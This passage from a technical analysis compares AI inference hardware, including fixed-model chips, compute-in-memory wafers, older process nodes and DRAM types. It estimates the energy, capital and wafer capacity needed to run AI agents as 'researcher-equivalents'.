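| 3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 8.7 |
| 5 | Never |

The chip's total lifetime savings are worth less than five months of savings at the initial rate. In the example, thirty sets would recover the cost of the masks in about three months, but ten sets never would. This result depends heavily on the assumed GPU cost of $1 per million tokens. At 30 cents, even thirty sets would never recover the $10 million.

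A large AI company could therefore afford new masks every few months. For research, the more serious problem is that an older model may be unable to do the most valuable work, however much the company spends. Fixed chips are better suited to routine work, such as summarising logs or writing simple code.

A fixed-model chip could also do the drafting in speculative decoding, where a newer model on GPUs checks the drafted tokens. An HC1 would suit this because it takes only about 0.06 milliseconds per token. An outdated draft model would slow the system but not make it less accurate, as long as both models divide text into the same tokens.

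### Arithmetic inside the SRAM

A chip with rewritable weights can also save energy by moving them less. In most processors, SRAM sends weights along wires to separate arithmetic units. Computing in memory instead puts simple arithmetic circuits inside the memory array.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, apply this to a whole wafer at 7 nm. Each of their memory arrays is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 SRAM cells that stores about 131,000 weights at 8 bits each. It multiplies them by the incoming numbers as follows:

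1. The array takes in the numbers one bit at a time.
2. It reads 32 rows of weights at once, and simple logic gates multiply each weight bit by an input bit. The result is 1 only if both bits are 1.
3. Small trees of adders sum the results.
4. A final adder shifts each sum according to the position of the input bit, as in long multiplication, and adds it to the running total.

Reading more rows at once would be faster but would require more adders, leaving less room for memory. With 32 rows, the wafer holds 54 GB, compared with 40 GB on Cerebras's 7 nm WSE-2 and 44 GB on the 5 nm WSE-3.

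Nobody has built Ouroboros. Its results come from a simulator that combines a memory model, logic designed with a predictive 7 nm kit, and network power figures scaled down from 32 nm. On average, the simulated wafer had 4.1 times the throughput and 4.2 times the energy efficiency of the systems Liu and colleagues compared it with. It used 84% less energy per token than a server with eight A100 GPUs, and 66% less than a simulated WSE-2.

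The comparison with the WSE-2 is the most informative for older nodes because both wafers use 7 nm transistors, so the saving comes from the design. A separate test supports this, since combining the dies into a wafer cut energy use by only 2%, while adding computing in memory cut it to 45% of the original level.

The wafer should also tolerate a poor manufacturing process. About 37 of its 13,900 cores would fail at the defect rate Liu and colleagues assume. At nearly three times that rate, which Epoch AI uses to illustrate Huawei's yields, about 107 cores would fail, or less than 1% of the total.

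The design has the usual shortage of SRAM. Its throughput advantage averages 5.4 times for models with 13 billion weights but only 2.8 times for those with 32 billion, because the larger models leave less room for KV caches. A trillion weights at 8 bits each would fill 19 wafers, not counting the caches.

Ouroboros also processes each token separately, so it gains little from processing a long passage in parallel. On T5-11B, whose encoder processes its input in parallel, Ouroboros had only 0.7 times the average throughput of the other systems. This suggests it would be a poor choice for prefill.

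### A language model on 55 nm transistors

*A 14.08-to-135.69Token/s ReRAM-on-Logic Stacked … Accelerator* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip built on a much older process, 55 nm. Four memory dies are stacked on the processor and connected to it by 2,048 small metal bumps. The dies contain resistive memory (ReRAM), which stores a bit as the electrical resistance of a material and keeps it without power.

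The stacked memory holds only 8 MB, far too little for a language model. Dong and colleagues use it to speed up speculative decoding. They compress the small draft model into codebooks, which are lists of shared blocks of weights, and store them in the ReRAM. The chip rebuilds the draft model's weights from these blocks. The large model's weights stay in external DRAM.

With four chips, the system generates 17.8 tokens per second on LLaMA2-7B and uses 123 mJ per token, which implies a total power draw of about 2.2 W. The chip is real, but the system figures are only partly measured because the comparison adds a standard LPDDR3 memory interface to this and competing designs.

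Most of the gain comes from compression. Storing the large model's weights in 4 bits each, with a circuit that limits the loss of accuracy, makes the system almost four times faster. The stacked memory then adds 10% to 46%, and better scheduling adds another 10% to 29%.

The chip shows that decode for one user doesn't need modern transistors. Each token requires about 14 billion operations, and the four chips have a combined peak of 9.3 trillion operations per second, which would be enough for over 600 tokens per second. Even at 55 nm, the system has far more arithmetic capacity than it can use, because memory limits its speed.

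Going back to 55 nm also has drawbacks. The HC1 uses about a tenth as much energy per token as the 55 nm chip while running a slightly larger model, although much of that difference comes from not having to fetch weights. In a data centre, matching the peak arithmetic of one GPU in Nvidia's NVL72 rack would take about 4,300 of the 55 nm chips, which rules them out for prefill and large batches. LLaMA2-7B is also much too weak to do AI research.

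### Ordinary DRAM and slower agents

Unlike SRAM, ordinary DRAM has room for both the weights and the KV caches, but its bandwidth is lower. Several companies have designed accelerators around LPDDR. Qualcomm's AI200 has 768 GB per card, enough for a trillion 4-bit weights and 59 caches of 4.5 GB. Intel's Crescent Island has 160 GB.

Corsair, from the American start-up d-Matrix, combines LPDDR with computing in memory. Each card has 2 GB of SRAM and up to 256 GB of LPDDR. In *The power of the middle lane*, an article for d-Matrix, Lynley (2026) explains that the SRAM does the active work while the DRAM stores models and context until the system needs them.

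Lynley recommends this arrangement for models with fewer than 100 billion weights, since larger models need many cards to hold their weights in SRAM. At 4 bits per weight, 100 billion weights would fill the SRAM on 25 cards, and a trillion would fill 250. Fewer cards could read the weights from LPDDR at every step, but the LPDDR's bandwidth would then limit the speed.

That speed may be acceptable if many agents share each read of the weights. Suppose a system has 16 chips with the same memory as Huawei's 950PR, 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s, which is probably similar to LPDDR. Together they have 2 TB of memory and 25.6 TB/s of bandwidth. With a trillion 4-bit weights and a 4.5 GB cache for each agent, decode would run at these speeds:

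| Agents | Data read per step | Tokens per second per agent | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 545 GB | 47 | 470 |
| 100 | 950 GB | 27 | 2,700 |
| 340 | 2,030 GB | 13 | 4,300 |

These figures are for chips that use all their bandwidth. Real systems may reach only about 30%, but speculative decoding can roughly triple the speed, so the two adjustments might cancel out.

Thirteen tokens per second is slow for a person waiting for an answer, but an agent running around the clock at that speed would write 1.1 million tokens a day. That is more than the low-case figure of 0.8 million for one researcher-equivalent. In the high case of 8 million tokens, one day's work would take the agent about a week. Ordinary DRAM therefore suits projects that can run many slow agents in parallel, but is a poor fit for long chains of dependent steps.

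### Is ordinary DRAM scarce too?

Replacing HBM with LPDDR avoids the advanced packaging that HBM needs, but the same few companies make both on the same kind of wafers. AMD (2026) called memory "a critical constraint across cloud and enterprise environments" when it bought the memory-optimisation company MEXT in June. AMD was promoting a remedy, but ordinary DRAM had by then become about as profitable as HBM, which supports the statement.

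LPDDR makes better use of scarce wafers when capacity matters most. Based on Chiam and colleagues' estimate of wafer use, the same wafers would hold three times as many KV caches if memory makers used them for LPDDR instead of current HBM.

The advantage in bandwidth is smaller. The 950PR gets 12.5 GB/s from each gigabyte of memory, while Nvidia's B300 gets 28 GB/s from each gigabyte of HBM. Because HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the 950PR's memory still provides about a third more bandwidth per wafer. But the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin delivers 76 GB/s per gigabyte and takes nearly four times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM, so it provides about 50% more bandwidth per wafer than the 950PR's memory.

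## Energy and capital per researcher-equivalent

Memory wafers are one of several scarce inputs. An operator also has to buy complete systems and pay for their electricity. Dividing both costs by the research labour a system supplies allows very different chips to be compared, if someone has tested or modelled them on similar work.

### Two formulas

The electricity for one researcher-equivalent is

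energy per day = N × e × PUE

and the hardware it occupies is

capital = price × N / (86,400 × R × U)

*N* is the number of output tokens in a day's work, 0.8 million in the low case and 8 million in the high case. *R* is the system's output in tokens per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. *e* is the energy per output token, including the energy for reading the prompt.

PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. *Position* (2026), which proposes judging inference by how efficiently it turns energy into tokens, gives an industry average of about 1.56 and 1.08 to 1.09 for leading sites. *U* is the share of the system's capacity that does useful work, which the same paper puts at 0.3 to 0.7 in practice.

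### The GPU baseline

In Epoch AI's calibrated model, a GB200 NVL72 rack generates about 400,000 output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The rack draws about 130 kW, so each output token takes 0.33 J. The earlier figure of 180 mJ assumed 1 kW per GPU and left out the rest of the rack. At 0.33 J per token, the high case of 8 million tokens takes 0.7 kWh a day, or 1.1 kWh at the average PUE.

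SemiAnalysis's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* puts the cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.9 million, including networking and storage. The modelled rack generates 34.6 billion tokens a day, enough for 4,320 high-case researcher-equivalents, so the hardware costs about $900 per researcher-equivalent. If the rack does useful work only half the time, that cost rises to $1,800.

Longer prompts raise both costs. The table applies the fall in throughput from Epoch AI's model to the high case, before data centre overhead:

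| Input tokens per request | Energy per output token | Energy per day | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.33 J | 0.7 kWh | $900 |
| 25,000 | 1.1 J | 2.4 kWh | $3,000 |
| 128,000 | 13 J | 29 kWh | $36,000 |

The fortyfold range is probably too wide for an agent that keeps its KV cache between steps. But even a tenfold increase would far exceed the 1.4-fold energy penalty for making a circuit at 7 nm instead of 3 nm.

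Benchmarks suggest that the baseline is optimistic. For the same request lengths and the Kimi K2.5 family of models, SemiAnalysis lists 5.06 million tokens per second per megawatt at the most efficient of three settings for the GB200 rack. This total must include input tokens, because that many output tokens would exceed even Epoch AI's idealised limit. With eight input tokens for each output token, the benchmark implies about 560,000 output tokens per second per megawatt, or 1.8 J per output token. That is more than five times the modelled figure, though the 1.8 J already includes a share of the cooling.

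The benchmark's prices and efficiency figures imply that a rack uses about 133 kW with these overheads. It would therefore generate 75,000 output tokens per second, enough for about 810 high-case researcher-equivalents. Each would use 4 kWh a day and $4,800 of hardware.

Part of the gap comes from speed, because Epoch AI lets each user's speed fall to 35 tokens per second, while the benchmark result is for about 64. Speed probably doesn't explain all of it. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* shows that raising simultaneous users from about 1,800 to 9,900 on DeepSeek V4 Pro cuts the cost per token by only a third. Epoch AI also extrapolated to a full rack from runs on much smaller systems, so the benchmark is more reliable.

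### Faster tokens use more energy

In SemiAnalysis' comparison of GB200 and GB300 racks running the Kimi models, the GB200 costs $0.06 per million tokens at 64 tokens per second per user and $0.33 at 103. This 60% increase in speed also multiplies the energy per token by six, because fewer users share each read of the weights. At the faster speed, an output token takes about 11 J and a high-case researcher-equivalent uses 24 kWh a day.

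Newer GPUs reduce this penalty but don't remove it. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analyse the cloud company CoreWeave's early results from running DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production rack of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. At 300 tokens per second per user, the rack generated about 96,000 output tokens per second per megawatt, or 10 J per token. The older GB300 could barely reach that speed and used 5.4 times as much energy per token. At 350 tokens per second, which only Rubin could reach, each token took 14 J.

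Uptime Institute (2026) warns that the same AI cluster can produce very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. An energy-per-token figure therefore means little without the model, context length and speed per user.

### Comparing the systems

The table gives the high case for models of roughly a trillion weights, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A dash means no comparable figure exists.

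| System | Energy per day | Hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 rack, modelled | 0.7 kWh | $900 | Derived from Epoch AI's model |
| GB200 rack, benchmarked | 4 kWh | $4,800 | Derived from measured throughput |
| Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | At least 1.4 kWh | – | Derived from specifications; compare with the modelled GB200 |
| Ascend 950DT with 950PR | – | At least $1,900 | Derived from specifications and reported prices; compare with the modelled GB200 |
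| Galileo at 12 nm | – | – | Simulated only on small models |
| Groq 3 with Rubin GPUs | – | – | Nvidia's efficiency claims are for much longer contexts |
| Cerebras CS-3 | – | – | Available estimate is for longer contexts |
| Taalas fixed-model chip | – | – | Tested only on an 8-billion-weight model |

CloudMatrix uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory bandwidth as the GB200 rack, which gives the 1.4 kWh figure. That ratio is appropriate for decode. The energy penalty would be larger for prefill, and could approach tenfold, because the GB200 does 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and the 910C has no 4-bit floating-point mode.

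With the newer Ascend chips, matching an ideal GB200 rack would take 144 of the 950DT and 240 of the 950PR. At the prices Reuters reported, those chips would cost $8.2 million, about twice as much as a complete GB200 rack. Servers, networking and storage would add to that.

The estimate for Cerebras's chips is rougher. The 40 or so CS-3s in Xie and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro draw about 1 MW and serve 256 long-context requests at once. *Cerebras Raised $6.4 Billion in the Biggest Chip IPO Ever* (Reyes, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured nearly 1,000 tokens per second on Kimi K2.6. If all 256 requests ran continuously at that speed, the system would generate about 256,000 tokens per second at 3.9 J each, and a high-case researcher-equivalent would use 8.7 kWh a day.

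The hardware would cost between $7,000 and $15,000 per researcher-equivalent. The lower figure uses the $20 million that Xie and colleagues give for 40 systems, which is close to the cost of the parts. The higher figure uses their separate comparison of 24 CS-3s with five GB300 racks, which implies about $1 million per system. Both figures leave out the time the wafers spend on prefill, so the real cost would be higher.

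On the same DeepSeek model, the GB200 benchmark implies 1.9 J per output token at its most efficient setting and 32 J when serving only about 41 users. The prompts were much shorter than those in the wafer estimate, but these figures do include prefill. They suggest that wafers use more energy per token than GPUs when generating tokens slowly in bulk, and less when generating them quickly.

Xie and colleagues report that the GB300 rack achieves 20 times the throughput of H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times at 120. Both GPUs use 5 nm-class transistors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the process node. The gain comes from lower-precision arithmetic, more memory, and a network that lets 72 chips work as one system. A company with older transistors would need to match those features before the transistors became its main disadvantage.

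### When money is the limit

Suppose an older chip produced tokens as fast as a GPU and cost the same, but used three times as much energy. That ratio is higher than the estimated 2.3-fold difference between a 12 nm circuit and a 3 nm one, and higher than the 2.5-fold difference in energy per operation between CloudMatrix and the GB200 rack.

How much higher energy use raises the total cost depends on the price of the hardware per watt. Drawing one watt continuously for five years uses 43.8 kWh, which costs $4.38 at $0.10 per kWh, slightly above the US industrial average. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), based on purchase orders for GB300 racks, gives a price of just under $5 million per rack and a power draw of 132–140 kW. The hardware therefore costs about $37 per watt, and electricity makes up 11% of the combined cost. Tripling the energy use adds 21% to that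 combined cost.

A data centre also has to provide space, cooling and electrical equipment, and landlords charge for these by the kilowatt. Data Gravity estimates that the whole facility bill comes to 18–26% of a rack's five-year cost. If that bill tripled, total cost would rise by 36–52%.

Ibarra and colleagues give an ownership cost of $1.84 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the benchmarked GB200 rack supplies a high-case researcher-equivalent for about $4 a day, which the threefold penalty would raise to about $6 at most. The same day's work would sell for $200 at the API price of $25 per million output tokens, excluding input charges. If long contexts made the hardware forty times less productive, the daily cost would be about $160 without the penalty and at most $240 with it. Even that is much less than the $1,250 that METR's figures imply for eight hours of human work on the NanoGPT speedrun.

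Low utilisation can raise the cost of a GPU-hour as much as inefficient transistors do. According to Data Gravity's figures, a GPU-hour costs $2.56 when customers use the rack 90% of the time and $3.84 when they use it 60% of the time. This 50% increase is about the same as the worst case for tripled power.

Electricity's share is small partly because Nvidia's hardware is expensive. The parts of a CS-3 cost only about $18 per watt. At that price, electricity would make up 20% of the combined cost, and tripling energy use would raise that cost by 39%. An older-node chip sold close to cost would be more sensitive to electricity prices than a GPU, though its owner might still pay less in total.

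### When grid power is the limit

An operator that cannot get a larger grid connection faces a different problem. *Position* describes it with a production function, an equation that gives the output obtainable from a set of inputs:

tokens per second = min(K / c, P / e) × U

*K* is the number of operations the chips can do per second after hardware losses, and *c* is the number of operations per token. *P* is the power that reaches the computers, which is the site's supply divided by its PUE. The first term is the limit set by the chips, and the second is the limit set by power. Economists call this a Leontief function, meaning that once one input has run out, adding more of the other doesn't increase output.

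An operator can tell which limit applies by comparing the power available per unit of arithmetic, P/K, with the energy the work needs per operation, e/c. Chips are the limit if P/K is larger, and power is if it is smaller. *K* has to be the throughput the chips achieve in service, because using their advertised peak can make a site look short of power when its chips are limited by memory.

Take a site with 100 MW of grid power and GB200 racks that perform as in the benchmark, at 133 kW each with overheads. It could supply this many high-case researcher-equivalents:

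| Racks installed | Normal energy | Three times the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 750 | 600,000 | 200,000 |

With 500 racks, a third of the site's power is spare. The less efficient chips draw on this spare power before they reduce output, so output falls by half. With 750 racks, the site has no spare power, and output falls by two-thirds.

Wasting a megawatt then costs an operator far more than the electricity itself. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives an all-in power draw of 2.12 kW per GPU, an ownership cost of $2.31 per GPU-hour for the largest buyers, and a retail price of $5.00. At those figures, an operator who rented out every GPU-hour at retail would earn about $11 million a year per megawatt after paying for the hardware and its running costs. The electricity would cost less than $1 million a year at $0.10 per kWh. Few operators sell everything at retail,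 but even a quarter of that margin would be about three times the electricity bill.

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras indicates how much a customer will pay for capacity. Reyes divides $20 billion by 750 MW and three years to get $8.9 million per megawatt per year. That figure is approximate because Xie and colleagues report that each instalment of capacity runs for three to four years and that the contract makes up nearly all of a $24.6 billion order backlog. Owning GB200s costs about $8.7 million per megawatt per year on SemiAnalysis's figures, so OpenAI pays about as much for a megawatt of wafers as a large company spends to own a megawatt of GPUs.

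By the same equation, lowering a site's PUE from 1.56 to 1.09 provides 43% more power for its computers, which would offset the estimated 1.4-fold penalty at 7 nm. *Position* collects measurements for models of about 65 billion weights on H100s in which storing weights in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the energy per token from 3.5 J to 1.2 J, though the measurements come from different test setups. A rival with newer chips can make both changes too.

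*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the idea to a whole country. It assumes 0.0005 Wh (1.8 J) per token, matching the GB200 benchmark result. It cites projections that AI in the United States will use 165–326 TWh of electricity in 2028, and puts training at 30–40% of AI electricity use. The remaining electricity could run roughly 70 to 155 million high-case researcher-equivalents with short prompts, or about 23 to 52 million if every chip used three times the energy. Long contexts would reduce both ranges, and the calculation assumes there are enough chips to use all that power.

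A Leontief function, in which energy and capital are used in fixed proportions, describes a data centre after its owner has chosen the chips. Before that, the owner can substitute capital for energy. For example, a designer can run more silicon at a lower voltage to do the same work with less electricity. Cerebras did roughly the reverse when it doubled the clock speed for the CS-4. Choosing an older node is also a trade-off between energy and capital, and it makes the most sense where electricity is plentiful and advanced chips are scarce, as in China.

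*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) allows for this with a more flexible constant elasticity of substitution function, in which a parameter sets how easily one input can replace another. The paper treats tokens as an intermediate input that combines with computing capital, human labour and model quality to produce the final answer. That is closer to how research works, since extra tokens cannot fully replace a better model or a person who knows which result matters. But without measured values for the parameter, the function cannot be used to calculate how many weaker or slower tokens would replace a good one.

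The baseline is also improving. Ibarra and colleagues find that Rubin produces nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at speeds up to about 100 tokens per second per user. At those speeds, a chip that used three times as much energy per token as a GB300 would use almost six times as much as Rubin. Rubin's advantage per dollar is somewhat smaller, because it costs $3.57 per GPU-hour to own, compared with $2.36 for the GB300. Newer chips therefore offer a larger advantage when power is the main constraint than when money is.

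### Moonwalk and the cost of designing a chip

The capital formula leaves out the cost of designing a chip. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) studies when that cost makes an older node the better choice. It models "ASIC clouds", data centres full of application-specific integrated circuits (chips built for one task), for Bitcoin mining, Litecoin mining, video conversion and deep learning.

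Each design has one-off costs for engineers, software tools, licensed circuit blocks and masks. These rise steeply at newer nodes. A set of masks cost $65,000 at 250 nm, $2.25 million at 28 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm. Newer nodes in return make each chip cheaper to run and each operation cheaper to produce. For the deep-learning chip, the model gave these results:

| | 40 nm | 28 nm | 16 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
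| One-off cost | $3.3 million | $4.3 million | $8.6 million |
| Power per trillion operations/s | 19.6 W | 7.4 W | 2.7 W |
| Lifetime cost per trillion operations/s | $100 | $44 | $18 |

Chips on nodes older than 40 nm could not meet the task's response-time limit. A GPU of the period had a lifetime cost of $17,580 per trillion operations per second.

A company can choose a node by calculating

total cost = one-off cost + B × (chip's lifetime cost / GPU's lifetime cost)

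where *B* is what it would otherwise spend on GPUs and both lifetime costs are per unit of performance. The 40 nm design is cheapest when *B* is between $3 million and $326 million. By the same formula, 28 nm is then cheapest up to about $2.9 billion, and 16 nm above that. Khazraee and colleagues concluded that the newest node was often a mistake for a new accelerator.

They also gave a simpler "two-for-two" rule for deciding whether to build a chip at all. Under this rule, a chip is worth building if the company already spends more than twice the chip's one-off cost on the task and the chip would at least halve the lifetime cost per unit of performance. The one-off cost then takes less than half the old budget, and the new machines take at most half.

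The $2.9 billion threshold looks high because the 28 nm specialised chips cut costs almost 400-fold compared with the GPU, so $2.9 billion of GPU work needed only about $7 million of 28 nm machines. Moving to 16 nm paid for itself once a company's bill for those machines exceeded about $7 million. Specialised chips have no such lead over the GPUs of 2026, which have much of the same hardware built in.

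For a 2026 buyer, a more useful version of the test is

break-even spending = extra design cost / share of lifetime cost saved

Design cost is a poor reason to avoid a new node at the volumes in which AI chips now sell. If a 3 nm design costs $1 billion more than a 7 nm one (an illustrative figure) and the newer node saves 10% of lifetime cost, it recovers the extra design cost for a company that would otherwise spend $10 billion on the older chips. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is twice that size, and the 27,000 GB200 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $105 billion at SemiAnalysis's price.

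The answer changes if the newer node saves very little. Moving from 7 nm to 3 nm speeds up decode by only about 10% when memory bandwidth stays the same, and each wafer costs more. If the newer node saved 2%, the break-even point would rise to $50 billion, and if it saved nothing, the older node would be cheaper at any volume. Moonwalk's conclusion could therefore still hold for a decode-only chip, though mainly because memory limits the chip's speed. The newer node saves much more on prefill.

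Smaller buyers are closer to the companies that Moonwalk considers. A start-up that expects to sell $500 million of chips could not justify spending an extra $1 billion on design. Moonwalk adds that cheaper designs let a company replace its chips more often as software changes, which matters when models change every few months.

However, the 7 nm class may not offer the full saving. Moonwalk estimates that layout labour per logic gate doubles between 28 nm and 16 nm because 16 nm needs double patterning. A 7 nm chip made without EUV needs double or quadruple patterning on its finest layers, which adds masks and design work. Designs are cheapest at 28 nm and older, but a chip for a large language model would be very big at those nodes.

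Fixed-model chips need new masks for every model, but using an older node with cheaper masks may not reduce the total mask cost. A large model has to be spread over many chips, each with its own pattern, and fewer weights fit on each chip at an older node. In Moonwalk's figures, mask cost rises 2.5-fold between 28 nm and 16 nm, while the number of transistors that fit on the largest die rises 3.2-fold. If the number of weights per chip grew at the same rate as the number of transistors, full mask sets for the whole model would cost about a fifth less at 16 nm than at 28 nm.

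## How many wafers it would take, and what runs short next

A cheap chip design on an older node adds research labour only if a foundry has wafers for it. Whether the bypass works in volume therefore depends on the total and free capacity at each node, and on what else a large number of extra chips would need.

### Capacity by node

Industry totals combine several nodes, so the capacity of each one has to be estimated. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, forecast that world capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 982,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 1.16 million in 2026.

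TSMC's accounts help to divide its part of that total. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 30% of its wafer revenue at 3 nm, 33% at 5 nm and 11% at 7 nm. Estimates of its 3 nm output run from nearly 150,000 wafers a month (TrendForce) to 160,000–175,000 (TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026)). With the relative wafer prices in *Defying Moore*, the output at 7 nm is

7 nm wafers = 3 nm wafers × (11 / 30) × (2.62 / 1.69)

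or 85,000 to 100,000 a month. The same method gives 205,000 to 240,000 at 5 nm.

A second estimate for 7 nm is higher. In *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap*, Global Semi Research (2026) relays an interview with an unnamed expert who said that TSMC's Fab 15B processes 4,500 to 5,000 wafers a day, or up to 150,000 a month. Some of those are 5 nm wafers.

OECD's *The chip landscape* gives logic capacity below 20 nm in September 2025, which includes 16, 14 and 12 nm. In 12-inch wafer equivalents, Taiwan had capacity for about 690,000 a month, the United States 370,000 and China 170,000. The other two of the five largest economies each had no more than China, so the five had between 1.24 and 1.58 million in total. Subtracting SEMI's 982,000 leaves 250,000 to 600,000 for everything from 16 to 10 nm. This range is rough because SEMI and the OECD may classify the same process differently.

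| Node | 12-inch wafers a month | Whose capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 10 nm | 250,000–600,000 | World, of which China perhaps 110,000–150,000 |
| 7 nm class | 85,000–150,000 | TSMC |
| 5/4 nm | 205,000–240,000 | TSMC |
| 7 nm and below | 1.16 million | World |

Samsung, Intel and SMIC account for most of the difference between TSMC's capacity and the world's. Intel may have the most capacity without EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that EUV processes bring in less than 20% of Intel's wafer revenue. But Intel makes chips almost entirely for itself, mainly CPUs, and TSMC reports that AI agents have revived demand for CPUs.

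### Idle lines and new ones

Until late 2025, 7 nm production had spare capacity. According to Global Semi Research, Fab 15B had long run at about 70% of capacity, which would have left 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month unused. The fab has since filled up. Demand for 6 and 7 nm chips rose, for reasons the expert couldn't identify, and 3 nm production took some of the space, because the later steps of 5 nm and 3 nm manufacturing share equipment. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* also reports that TSMC is moving some 3 nm layers to other fabs.

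TSMC may still have a little spare 7 nm capacity. Its revenue from 7 nm fell by about 5% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while its total revenue rose 12%. But the fall could equally have come from converting 7 nm production lines to newer nodes.

Memory fabs can't make up the shortfall. The OECD finds that most capacity between 6 and 22 nm is for memory, and that those fabs generally cannot make anything else.

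Conversion is mostly taking capacity away from older nodes. TSMC is turning 5 nm lines into 3 nm ones, which is fairly cheap because 3 nm reuses 85–90% of the tools. Part of Fab 15B will become a 3 nm line with a capacity of 25,000 wafers a month. TSMC had planned its second Japanese fab for 7 nm-class chips but has switched it to 3 nm.

A few projects will add capacity at 12 to 16 nm. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden whose nodes include 12 and 16 nm. Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined* reports that Intel and the Taiwanese foundry UMC plan to start 12 nm production in Arizona in 2027. GlobalFoundries plans a new fab in Malta, New York, but *Fab Tracker April 2026* (2026) lists no date for it. *TSMC limits mature-node expansion and eases pressure on PMIC suppliers* (Liu, 2026) reports that TSMC intends to expand very little at mature nodes generally.

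A 7 nm line without EUV that makes 25,000 wafers a month might cost $4–7 billion. Its cost per wafer of monthly capacity would probably fall between that of UMC's newest fab and that of leading-edge fabs. The UMC fab cost $5 billion and has an initial capacity of 30,000 wafers a month at 22 and 28 nm, or about $167,000 per wafer of monthly capacity. At the leading edge, SEMI expects annual equipment spending to rise from $26 billion in 2024 to over $50 billion in 2028, while capacity grows by 550,000 wafers a month. That implies about $290,000 per wafer of monthly capacity, before the cost of buildings.

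Construction would cause the longer delay. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A foundry that started building now would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. TSMC said it doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size. It made an exception for 3 nm because of AI demand, and a customer who wanted more 7 nm capacity would have to persuade it to make another exception.

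### Wafers for a million researcher-equivalents

In the high case of 8 million tokens a day, a million researcher-equivalents need

1,000,000 × 8,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 93 million output tokens per second

The number of wafers is then

wafers = (93 million / tokens per second per system) × wafers per system

For the Kimi models, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the GPU system is Nvidia's GB200 rack, which has 72 GPUs with two very large dies each. A wafer has room for about 70 such dies. Nvidia can switch off the defective parts of a die and use the rest. If that makes 60 dies per wafer usable, the rack's 144 dies take 2.4 wafers.

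The SRAM system is 12 Cerebras CS-3s, which hold 500 GB of weights and have 28 GB left over, enough for 100 KV caches of 280 MB each. Each user gets 1,000 tokens per second, close to what Artificial Analysis measured on Kimi K2.6.

| System | Users per copy of the weights | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per system | Processor wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 CS-3s | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.1 million |
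| 12 CS-3s | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| 12 CS-3s | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 11,000 |
| GB200 rack, fast setting | 120 | 103 | 12,500 | 18,000 |
| GB200 rack, slow setting | 1,170 | 64 | 75,000 | 3,000 |

The number of users who share the weights matters more than the choice of chip. An SRAM system with one user needs a hundred times as many wafers per user as the same system with 100 users, because the weights fill 12 wafers either way. GPUs need the fewest wafers per user at the slow setting because a rack has room for more than a thousand caches. At the fast setting, they need more wafers than Cerebras and give each user only a tenth of the speed.

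The comparison favours Cerebras in two ways. The GPU figures include prefill and the CS-3 figures don't, and the CS-3s may not sustain 1,000 tokens per second for 100 users at once. The GPU figures assume that each rack holds one copy of the model.

Longer contexts require more wafers. With 128,000 tokens, each cache takes 4.5 GB, so a set for 100 agents grows to 22 wafers and the total to about 20,000. If a GB200 rack only decoded for 1,000 such agents, at 30% of its peak bandwidth and without speculative decoding, it would generate about 29,000 tokens per second. At that rate, the GB200 racks would take roughly 7,500 wafers in total.

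On older nodes, the short-context example would look like this:

- **7 nm.** A wafer holds 40 GB, so 100 users need 14 wafers. At half the speed, the total is about 26,000 wafers.
- **16 nm.** A wafer holds 18 GB, so 100 users need 30 wafers. At a quarter of the speed, which is a guess, the total is about 110,000.

The 7 nm wafers needed for a million researcher-equivalents are only five to nine days of TSMC's estimated output at that node. But a million is a small target. The 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could supply about 39 million on the same short prompts, even if the GB300 did no better than the GB200. Matching that would take seven to twelve months of TSMC's entire 7 nm output.

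These totals count only processors, not memory. The 1,235 GPU racks at the slow setting also contain 16.5 petabytes (PB) of HBM, which takes as much wafer capacity as about 50 PB of ordinary DRAM by Chiam and colleagues' ratio. The CS-3 has no HBM, but each one normally comes with a 6 TB memory server, and 11,000 servers would contain 67 PB of ordinary DRAM. GPU racks have some ordinary DRAM too, which would narrow the difference. Even so, a design without HBM can use as many memory wafers as one with it, unless the operator shares the servers or leaves them out.

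### Power and data centre space

The same example shows how much electricity and space the systems would need. The figures assume 25 kW per Cerebras-style wafer and three wafers per rack, as in the CS-4:

| | Power | Racks |
|---|---|---|
| GB200, slow setting | 160 MW | 1,200 |
| CS-3, 100 users per copy | 280 MW | 3,700 |
| 7 nm wafer at half the speed | 650 MW | 8,700 |

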